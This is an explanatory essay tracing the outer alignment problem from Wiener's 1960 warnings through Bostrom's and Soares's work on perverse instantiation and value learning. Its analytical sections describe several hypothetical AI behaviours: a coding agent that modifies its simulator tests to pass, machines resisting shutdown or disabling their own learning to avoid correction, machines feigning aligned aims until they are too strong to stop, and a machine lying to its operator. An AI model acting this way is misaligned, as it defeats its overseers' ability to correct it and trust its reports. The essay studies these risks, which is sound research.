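# The outer alignment problem before it had a name: warnings about misspecified objectives, 1960 to 2016

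## Wiener's 1960 warning: literal machines that cannot be stopped in time

In AI safety, the outer alignment problem is the difficulty of giving a machine an objective that matches what its designers want. It got its name in 2019, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the danger in 1960, and others, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on it earlier in the 2010s.

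An objective, or objective function, is the formal rule a machine uses to score outcomes or actions, and the machine tries to maximise that score. Intent is what the designers wanted, whether or not they managed to write it down. Suppose a video site wants a program that recommends videos people will be glad to have watched. Nobody can measure gladness across millions of viewers, so the engineers use minutes watched as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. They train the program by reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to favour the actions that earn it more of a numerical reward. If a viewer watches a suggested video for eleven minutes, the program receives a reward of eleven, and over many such trials it shifts towards whatever keeps people watching. The proxy usually matches the intent well enough, but when someone stays up watching until four in the morning and regrets it, the program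 still receives a high reward. The program is working as built, but its objective is wrong, which researchers call misspecification.

The name "outer alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes this fault from another one. Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment as closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment as closing the gap between the training objective and the goal that the trained system ends up pursuing. Their example of an inner failure is an agent in a maze that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, where every door in training is red. An agent that has learned to reach doors will score the same in training as one that has learned to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and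 some red objects that are not doors, the second agent will competently go to the wrong place. The fault there is in what the agent learned, whereas in the video site example it is in the reward. Hubinger and colleagues define the inner problem only for trained systems that themselves search for high-scoring options, and they allow that engineers might avoid it by preventing such systems from arising. Engineers can't avoid the outer problem this way, because somebody always has to choose the training objective.

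### The article in *Science*

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He had already raised this concern in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, which rejected it. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes the draft, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask of them and not what we ought to ask. Computers were still rare then. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004).

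Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to features such as pieces won or lost and mobility, adds them up for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. Between games, a learning program also reviews the record of past play, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games that ended in a win, and uses those weights from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the checkers program was markedly better than the man who had programmed it, though still clumsy in the end game. He credited it with originality, and Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible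 worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that early researchers often justified machine learning on that ground.

Before discussing checkers, Wiener argued that machines act faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, and can do so without being more intelligent. Even if people can in principle understand every element of a machine's behaviour, their criticism comes too late if understanding takes a year and the task takes a minute. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he reacts.

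Later in the article, Wiener compared this problem to a physiological one. Human control works by feedback. We act, see what happened, and correct. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator who has a working off-switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing has much the same problem. Wiener thought automation made this worse, because the designer no longer has in mind many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

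Wiener took the case of nuclear war most seriously. Programmers would have to train a learning machine on a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory do not correspond to what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. This is the closest of his examples to the modern problem, because a learning system optimises a proxy and nobody can safely find out beforehand that the proxy is bad.

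The other examples are more familiar. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns before his master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a talisman grants a man three wishes, and he first asks for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the boy, and offers him £200 from the company in consolation. The second wish brings the son back as a ghost, and the third sends the ghost away.

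In each of these cases the harm occurs before anyone stops it, but for a different reason. The bottle factory is slow, and its owner could shut it on any afternoon if he knew how sales stood. The apprentice knows exactly what is going wrong but doesn't know the word that would stop it. The father has no remedy, because his son is already dead.

### What the famous sentence requires

Later writers quote a sentence from near the end of the article. In it, Wiener considered a machine that we use for our purposes but cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started it, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it finishes. He wrote that we need to be certain we have given such a machine "the purpose which we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

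Wiener's warning is usually quoted in a shorter form. Russell's slide deck *AI: The Story So Far* puts it beside the name of King Midas, who wished that all he touched would turn to gold. Russell keeps the statement that we cannot interfere with the machine, but an ellipsis replaces Wiener's explanation that the action is too fast and irrevocable, and that we lack the data to intervene.

Wiener's reason turns his warning from a general caution into an argument with two parts. A badly stated purpose is an ordinary nuisance as long as somebody notices and rewrites it, so disaster requires both a bad purpose and a lost chance to correct it. A designer can therefore state the purpose better, or make the machine slower, its actions easier to undo, or its progress easier to see. Without that reason, a perfect statement of purpose would seem to be the only protection.

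Russell gives a different reason why people could not step in. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off-switch, because it cannot achieve much once it is off. He proposes leaving the robot uncertain about what people want, so that it has reason to let them switch it off. This would not help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machinery would never have resisted him. Better gauges and a slower conveyor belt would help him, but they would do little against a machine that can foresee people trying to switch it off. Wiener's argument covers even crude machines, but it depends on people lacking the time or information to intervene. Russell's applies even when people have both, though only to machines that can reason about their own shutdown.

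Russell does mention irreversibility elsewhere. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) trace the risk to the unpredictability and "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives, and they credit Wiener with having stated the problem clearly. They added the comparison of intelligence, which Wiener had explicitly said his argument did not need.

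### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Four years after the article, Wiener returned to the tales in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion, and explained more exactly that their magic is dangerous because it is literal-minded. It gives you what you asked for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". A man who wishes for £200 and does not add that his son must survive will get £200 whether his son lives or dies. A machine that plays a war game for victory will likewise pursue victory even if its own side perishes, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. In both cases, the harm comes from failing to specify who must survive.

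The book also explains why badly stated purposes usually do little harm. We usually get what we want in steps, comparing each result with what we expected. The feedback "goes through us", as Wiener put it, so we can turn back, or complete a vague purpose as we see where it leads. If the feedback loop runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the designer has to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

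Engineers of the day had an answer to this, the fail-safe device. A pump that might break down, for example, would be designed to empty itself of water rather than explode. Wiener accepted the technique for dangers that people already understand. It is of very little use against a danger nobody has recognised, because the engineer has to know which failure to make harmless. This limit matters for misspecification, where the trouble lies in whatever the designers did not think of. A general stop, such as the handle in the car, can still work against surprises if someone is watching and has time to reach it, so its usefulness depends on the condition in the 1960 sentence.

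Finally, Wiener wrote that people have always had partial and inadequate views of their own purposes, but that the results were fairly harmless because people lacked the technical means to carry those purposes very far. If he was right, our long record of getting by with vague goals is poor evidence about what happens once machines can carry out such goals fully.

Wiener did not think that every purpose could be reduced to rules. Nobody can doubt whether a game of checkers is won, but translation has no test that conclusive. He proposed having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second machine translate it back, a test he called necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A translation can pass this test and still be bad. He recommended including an expert human translator in the system as a critic, who would teach the machine by exercises as a schoolteacher does. In this short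 passage of the book, he was already using human judgement in place of an objective that nobody can write down.

### Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, disputed Wiener's interpretation of it in *Science* on 16 September 1960. A machine is not a genie, Samuel wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It does not work by magic, it has no will, and, barring the odd malfunction, nothing comes out that has not gone in. Pessimists Archive records that he included the words "Wiener to the contrary" in this last claim. Any intentions the machine seems to show are those of its programmer, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel argued that to believe otherwise is to believe in magic or to hold that the human will is an illusion.

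Samuel's reply fails to answer the war game because, in writing "as specified in advance", he treats what the programmer specified and what the programmer intended as the same thing. Wiener's argument rests on the difference between them. A machine with no will of any kind could be given the rule "win on points" and derive subsidiary aims by exactly the procedure Samuel describes. If sacrificing the cities gains points, that will be one of those aims, even though the machine has added nothing of its own. Samuel's description of a machine that faithfully works out the consequences of its instructions therefore supports Wiener's warning.

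The view Samuel attacked does have some basis in Wiener's article. Wiener compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and warns that the rule of machines foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler is drawing nearer. He also cites the tale of the fisherman and the genie, in which the genie is not literal-minded but has decided to kill whoever frees him. A reader could fairly conclude that Wiener feared a rebellion, and Hong, writing four decades later, still summarises the article as being about the dominance of humans by machines. Wiener's other statements suggest otherwise. When an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", by which he meant laziness in people.

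Samuel had a better argument, which he made more clearly in later statements. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1964 he explained his view to *Fortune*. By then, according to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, the program consistently beat him. In Wiener's book, Samuel regained the lead after some practice, so the order of events is not quite clear. Samuel held that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it is to simulate. In his view, people can build such machines only as fast as they come to understand them, and their control grows with their understanding. If he was right, the gap Wiener feared between what a machine does and what its makers can follow would never grow very wide.

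There are two difficulties with it. First, Samuel told Burck that the program won because it could carry out an analysis "in a few seconds that would take man years to make". He meant to make the machine seem less impressive, but a person who needs years to repeat the analysis cannot check it before the move, which was Wiener's point about speed. Second, as Hubinger and colleagues describe, engineers now build capable systems by specifying an objective and a learning algorithm, not by programming the individual parameters. They can understand the training procedure without understanding the system it produces. Samuel's own program, which adjusted its own weights, was an early and mild instance of this.

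Samuel returned to the matter once more after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented approvingly on an older and calmer paper of Wiener's, which he dated to 1952. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and he thought it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". This is a fair account of the two decades after 1960. Wiener had not estimated how likely any of his disasters was. His evidence for the nuclear case was little more than the remark that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia and the United States were toying with such machines.

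It is weaker as a verdict on the argument, which is about what to expect when machines act too quickly or irreversibly for people to correct them. In the same comment, Samuel observes that computers were mainly used for storing and processing information, and that the automatic factory Wiener imagined was still not fully realised. People could read the output of those computers before acting on it. Samuel also quotes a line from the 1952 paper that he might have compared with his own 1960 reply. Wiener had written there that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than those of an independent will.

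## How optimisation sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out: King Midas and perverse instantiation

In the Greek legend, King Midas got his wish for a golden touch and starved because his food turned to gold too. His wish left out that he also wanted to eat. Russell (2014) described the problem mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

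A machine may interfere with things its objective doesn't mention because they usually take up resources it could use for that objective. If a machine had to maximise gold and could turn anything into it, as Midas could, every loaf it left as bread would mean less gold. It would have no reason to touch things that had no bearing on its score.

### Gold and food

Suppose Midas has 100 units of resources to divide between gold (g) and food (f), and their true value to him is ln g + ln f. Each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, so an equal split is best for him. But he asks only for gold, and the machine that serves him keeps moving units from food to gold. The last column of the table shows the value to him if the formula is √g + √f instead.

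| Gold | Food | ln g + ln f | √g + √f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 10.1 |
| approaching 100 | approaching 0 | falls without limit | approaches 10 |

If Midas starts with 20 units of gold and 80 of food, he benefits from the wish at first. Under the logarithmic rule, his value rises from 7.4 to 7.8 as the split becomes equal, and at 60 units of gold it has hardly dropped. Nearly all the damage comes at the end. When the machine halves his last unit of food, he loses 0.69 of value from food and gains only 0.005 from gold. The machine continues because only gold affects its score.

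With square roots, which also have diminishing returns, Midas loses less than a third of his value even when all the food is gone. Under the logarithmic rule food is essential, meaning that no quantity of gold makes up for having almost none. Russell's claim about extreme values holds under both rules, since the food goes to zero either way, but the loss is unlimited only if the omitted good is essential and the machine can reach all of it. If Midas had locked 10 units of food in a larder, he would have ended with a value of 6.8 under the logarithmic rule.

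### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) start from the Midas story and prove a general version of it. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and is better off when any of them rises, but physical limits prevent them all from rising together. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

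Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher. They remark that this result is unsurprising and may not even be bad.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is bad. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of physically possible states of the world with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for any u and any incomplete proxy, there is a floor for some omitted attribute low enough that optimisation eventually lowers the human's utility to u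 or below. Conversely, if the condition fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

In the logarithmic version of the Midas example, food has no lower limit on its scale, because 0.01 units can always become 0.001, and Midas's value falls each time. In the square-root version, the lower limit is zero food, where Midas still has a value of 10.

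Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and something similar happens with any other pair. This example is milder than the theorem because the limit on the squares keeps every attribute within 10 of zero, so the loss can't grow indefinitely. The best ranking scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20, while one that maximises revenue and engagement equally scores about 7 on each and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.

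The theorem matters mainly because designers cannot list everything they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares objectives to contracts, which economists expect to be incomplete. A designer may leave something out because they didn't think of it, couldn't engineer a reward for it, or sensibly put off the decision until more is known.

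### Objectives that leave nothing out

Later work shows that a complete list of what people care about would not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Suppose Midas remembers food and asks the machine to maximise 9,999 ln g + ln f. The machine will give him 99.99 units of gold and 0.01 of food, which is worth 0 to him. The paper proves that, when the possible states are bounded, a disastrous proxy of this kind exists exactly when at least one efficient outcome is disastrous. An outcome is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. The paper does not estimate how often designers would get the rates so badly wrong.

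Midas's wish was also flawed because gold is mainly useful for buying other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designers also give it M/20 for each step it spends in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. An agent that maximises its average reward will stay in the intermediate state forever, because going on to the goal would earn it much less per step on average.

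If very large errors in a proxy are not especially rare, a strong search will tend to find options that score well because of such an error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Earlier analyses often assumed that a proxy's error is independent of the true goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dropping this assumption makes no qualitative difference when extreme values of both the error and the goal are very rare. They also give an example with more frequent large errors, in which the rate of over-optimisation depends on how common those errors are.

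The most ambitious of these results comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. For objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, they calculate a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single safe outcome, and the other is 1/p, where p is the best average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Designers don't know in advance which safe outcomes will be possible, so they have to list many alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the list needs about a million entries.

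Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The reward omits the grid's margin of safety, and the eventual result may be a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any one failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

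The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but people don't judge outcomes that way. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value. They argue that the bound stays large, but only by assuming that either all the outcomes in a cluster are possible or none are. That seems doubtful for broad clusters. There is nearly always some way to keep the lights on without hurting anyone, and if the agent could recognise that whole cluster as good, p would be close to 1 and the long list of alternatives would be unnecessary. The result is therefore most worrying for designers who cannot convey such broad categories to a machine.

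### "Make us smile"

Bostrom also uses the Midas story, as Daily Grail reports from one of his talks. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, meaning that the machine satisfies its goal in a way that defeats the intent behind it. His main example, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) summarises, concerns a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field. Its programmers give it the goal "make us smile" and imagine it telling jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they add "without directly interfering with our facial muscles", it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

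Bostrom thinks programmers miss these solutions because people habitually filter out ideas so far from what they expect. A machine without this habit would judge jokes and facial paralysis only by how well they produce smiles. Even if it understood what the programmers meant, its goal would still be to produce smiles.

Bostrom calls such failures malignant, which *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as ending in an existential catastrophe. Most failed AI projects are harmless because the machine doesn't do much. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, a malignant failure gives us no second try and presupposes a great deal of success, because only a very competent machine could cause one. The guide compares two mistakes with a satellite navigation device. If you wire it wrongly, it will probably not work at all. If you type in the wrong address,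 which is like misspecifying an objective, it will take you efficiently to the wrong place.

Misspecification alone doesn't make a failure malignant, however. A machine that paralysed one volunteer's face would do terrible harm, but people would quickly end the project. Bostrom's conclusion also requires a machine with a decisive advantage over everyone who might stop it, which he argues for separately.

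Even a goal without vague words such as "happy" can leave much unspecified. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points this out about Bostrom's other well-known goal, maximising the number of paperclips. Programmers would have to decide whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether a clip still counts if no paper or people are left to use it. Petersen notes that the machine becomes considerably less threatening if a paperclip must have a realistic chance of being useful. The same English phrase could thus produce a lethal machine or a fairly tame one, depending on how programmers settle these details.

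### The happiness recogniser

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, illustrates perverse instantiation with a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine that acts to produce as many of these emotions as possible. Soares argues that such a machine would mostly manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

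Soares asks the reader to picture a space whose three axes are the number of human-shaped objects that appear to be happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all of human experience lies in one small region of this space, where the objects are people about two metres tall. But the highest counts are possible only with very small objects, and the smallest devices that can imitate happiness have little moral worth. Hibbard's objective includes only the count, so size and worth influence the machine's choices only through their effect on the count.

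In linear programming, the maximum of an objective always occurs at a corner of the space of possibilities, or along an edge that includes its corners. Soares claims only that something similar tends to happen more generally, for similar reasons. The gold-and-food example fits this pattern, because the amount of gold is greatest at one end of the range, where there is no food, while Midas's true value is greatest in the middle.

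This also explains why patches fail. If the programmers require real people, the machine may drug those people, and if the programmers forbid drugs, it may manipulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each prohibition rules out one extreme solution, but the machine is still maximising the count, so it moves to the nearest one that the rules permit. Soares thinks it would be imprudent to run such a machine even if its programmers expected it to find no more bad solutions, because it would still be searching for them.

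Another of his examples concerns the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested in 2007 that a machine could acquire curiosity and a desire for beauty if its goal were to find new regularities that let it compress its observations. People who make discoveries do something like this. But Soares describes an easier way for the machine to score well, which is to build a device that produces a long stream of data from a simple pattern and encrypts it so that it looks like noise. When the device reveals the key, the whole stream suddenly becomes compressible. Soares calls this an unforeseen maximum, because the goal fits the typical cases people have in mind but something else scores highest.

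He also gives one real example. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ran on physical hardware, and the resulting circuit used the printed tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines. In a simulation containing only the features that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. This harmless result supports the claim that a search will exploit features its designers never considered, but it doesn't show how much harm this does.

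Soares concludes that correctly specifying what to value by hand is "difficult if not impossible". He assumes here, without argument, that human value is complex and fragile, so that a failure on one dimension can destroy nearly all of it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose thesis this is, compares such a failure to dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. The logarithmic Midas has fragile values in this sense, unlike the square-root Midas. Some things people care about, such as staying alive, are plainly essential, but it is less clear how many others are.

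### Weaker optimisation and human correction

The premise of scarcity is hard to dispute, but the argument also assumes that the machine optimises very hard and that nobody revises its objective. If the machine had stopped at 60 units of gold, Midas would have been fine. Soares himself calls limited optimisation a promising avenue, and Marklund and colleagues prove a result in its favour, Goldilocks' Law. It states that, under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and degree of optimisation does better than an agent that knows nothing, however few bits designers convey about their preferences. Developers already limit optimisation when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its original behaviour. The law guarantees that a suitable degree exists but does not show how to find it, and limiting optimisation also gives up some of what a more capable machine could do.

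*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained systems do not fully satisfy their objectives, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot always reaches or approaches the maximum. The paper counts this shortfall as a further source of risk, because a system that falls short of a bad objective does not necessarily end up closer to what people want.

Bostrom considered a machine that aims for "enough" instead of the maximum, such as one that has to make exactly a million paperclips. He argued that after making them, it would still assign some tiny probability to having miscounted, so it would go on making paperclips or build an enormous computer to check. If the programmers told it to stop at 95 per cent confidence, he argued, nothing would guarantee that it reached 95 per cent in a way people would find natural. The first argument works only against a machine that is still maximising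 its probability of success. The second is weaker, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't make a disaster likely. *Superintelligence 12* also mentions short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, both of which would make vast projects less worthwhile.

A commenter on the guide proposed asking for ten paperclips and then nothing, with the world otherwise left to go on as usual. This resembles a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, in which the robot must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. They expect this to be hard to build, because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

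Their other remedy is regular human correction. At fixed intervals the human checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy much of an omitted good for a tiny gain, so the human's safest choice would be to switch it off at once. The remedy works if the robot never wastes resources and the proxy always includes whatever the human currently values most at the margin. When the logarithmic Midas has 90 units of gold and 10 of food, he values an extra unit of food nine times as much as an extra unit of gold, so he should ask for food until the split is nearly equal. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes alone, repeated corrections lead to the best possible state.

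This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, a condition much like Wiener's about machines too fast to interrupt. The robot must also leave people free to change its objective. Russell and Bostrom both doubt that a very capable machine would allow this. Russell doubts it partly because of his off-switch argument. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he also expects a capable system to acquire resources, because they help it succeed at its task. Bostrom adds that the machine might pretend to share the programmers' aims until it was too strong for them to stop. He therefore wants a superintelligence that is safe even after it escapes.

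If they are right, correction fails with the machines that need it most, though the owners of a recommendation system can still revise its objective. Their answer also has what IEET's summary calls "significant epistemic costs". If a machine may be pretending, its good behaviour is weak evidence that its objective is right. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the machine keep learning what people want while it works, by taking feedback and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They do not settle when this would avert catastrophe.

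## Teaching a machine what to value: Bostrom's value-loading problem and Soares's value learning problem

If an objective is dangerous because it leaves things out, one remedy is to include everything people care about. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem and devotes a chapter of *Superintelligence* to it. He thinks designers will have to solve it eventually, because confining a superintelligence can only work for a while.

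Bostrom rejects the idea of specifying a machine's values by listing every possible world and assigning each a value, because nobody could do it, according to the blog Productivity Readers in its chapter notes, *Superintelligence* (2020). Even chess has too many positions for such a table.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. She needs to give it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. She can't just type the word "happiness". If she defines it as pleasure, she must then define pleasure, and so on until she reaches terms the programming language already contains. Bostrom compares this to vision. People recognise a face at a glance and suppose the task is simple, but programmers found it extremely hard to write instructions for it. He thinks our values seem simple to us for the same reason.

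*Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, also explains a problem of timing. An unintelligent machine may be unable to represent any human value, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist attempts to change its motives. Designers probably can't avoid this by finishing the machine before they turn it on, because it has to run for a time and learn about the world to acquire the necessary concepts.

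Bostrom surveys several ways to load values:

| Route | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | Programmers write the values in code | Most human values are too complex |
| Evolutionary selection | Designers breed many programs and keep those that behave well | A program can pass the test in a way nobody intended |
| Reinforcement learning | The machine earns reward for good behaviour | A capable machine may take control of its reward |
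| Associative value accretion | The machine acquires values from experience, as people do | The human mechanism is hard to copy |
| Motivational scaffolding | Designers give the machine temporary goals and replace them once it has the concepts to understand the intended ones | The machine may resist the replacement |
| Value learning | The machine works out from evidence which values to promote | Designers must specify what it is supposed to be learning about |

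He also considers adjusting the motives of digital copies of human brains, and organising many agents into institutions whose members check one another.

Value learning appealed to Bostrom because the machine's final goal never changes. He imagined writing down some values, sealing them in an envelope, and giving the machine the goal of promoting whatever the envelope describes. The machine has to guess at the contents, but it has no reason to resist better evidence about them, because that evidence helps it achieve the goal it already has. A machine with temporary goals would have a reason to resist its designers replacing them, because it would then achieve less of them. Bostrom did not know how to specify in code what the "envelope" is or what would count as reading it correctly.

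### Learning from labelled outcomes

Soares starts from an analogy with recognising cats in videos. Nobody can write a rule that reliably picks out cats, but engineers can build a system that learns to do so from labelled examples. He considers teaching values in the same way, using labelled outcomes as the examples.

His simplified machine uses its observations to build a world-model, a causal account of how things are and how its actions would change them. It uses this model to predict the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the best one. Programmers supply examples of outcomes labeled by how good they are, and these labels change how the machine rates other outcomes.

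Any set of examples fits more than one rule, however, and the machine may learn the wrong one. Soares repeats an old parable about an algorithm trained on photographs to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographers took the pictures without tanks on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one. The algorithm did very well, even on pictures held back for testing, but it failed on new pictures because it had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

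Suppose programmers label many real scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of pointless suffering as bad. These labels fit a simple rule that happy-looking, human-shaped things are valuable, so the machine might build the same puppets as Hibbard's machine would. The programmers could easily forget to include a smiling dummy labelled as worthless, because its worthlessness seems too obvious to mention. Soares adds that tests are unlikely to catch the mistake, since people who overlook something in training will probably overlook it in testing too.

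The machine could instead ask about whatever its examples leave unclear, but then it needs a way to identify which questions matter. Soares imagines a machine that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. The examples leave all of these questions open, and they don't indicate that brains matter more than wind.

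Even a machine that has learned the right rule may fail to identify what the rule refers to when its model of the world changes. Soares gives the example of a machine built to make diamond. Its programmers think of physics in terms of atoms, so they label each outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's world-model. Later the machine discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model doesn't have atoms as basic objects, so the tool finds no carbon and every outcome in that model is rated zero. If the machine is 99.999 per cent sure of the new physics, its choices will depend entirely on the remaining 0.001 per cent chance that indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere.

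This is the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of basic things a model contains. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. Soares suggests that a machine might do the same by working out what the original labels described and attaching them to the corresponding things in its new model. He considers this promising but far from usable.

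The machine might also remove its own ability to learn. Suppose it rates a world full of smiling dummies at 90 and a world of contented people at 60, and it predicts that further labels will lower its rating of the dummies to 5. By its current ratings, it does better to delete its learning mechanism now and make the dummies, because if it keeps learning it will end up making the world of people instead. Soares doubts that protected sections of code would stop a machine capable enough to understand and modify itself. He wants the machine to give a low rating to disabling its own learning, even when it could do so. This is part of what he calls corrigibility, or not resisting correction, and he knew of no complete proposal for achieving it.

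This danger depends on the machine treating its current ratings as final. Bostrom's envelope reader would treat them as guesses, and would welcome new labels if it thought they were good evidence of what the envelope contains. People don't behave like Soares's machine either. Bostrom says in a footnote that we don't try to disable the processes that change our values, partly because we are not well described as maximisers of a utility function. A participant in the reading group asked why Bostrom expected machines to be so different.

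### Learning from the operator

Soares also proposes having the machine model its operator. A machine that models people well may already have enough information to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. Designers would mark one part of its world-model as the operator, write rules for extracting preferences from that part, and let those preferences set the ratings. Soares calls this a "do what I mean" design. An existing technique of this kind was inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Russell described in 2000. It infers what reward would explain observed behaviour.

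Soares argues that the versions available in 2015 did not capture the whole problem. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous, report that he is safe, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. If the operator trusts the report, she may prefer the second outcome, because she believes her friend is safe and her own life is better. She would be horrified if she knew the facts. The machine therefore has to satisfy her preferences about the world, not just about what she observes.

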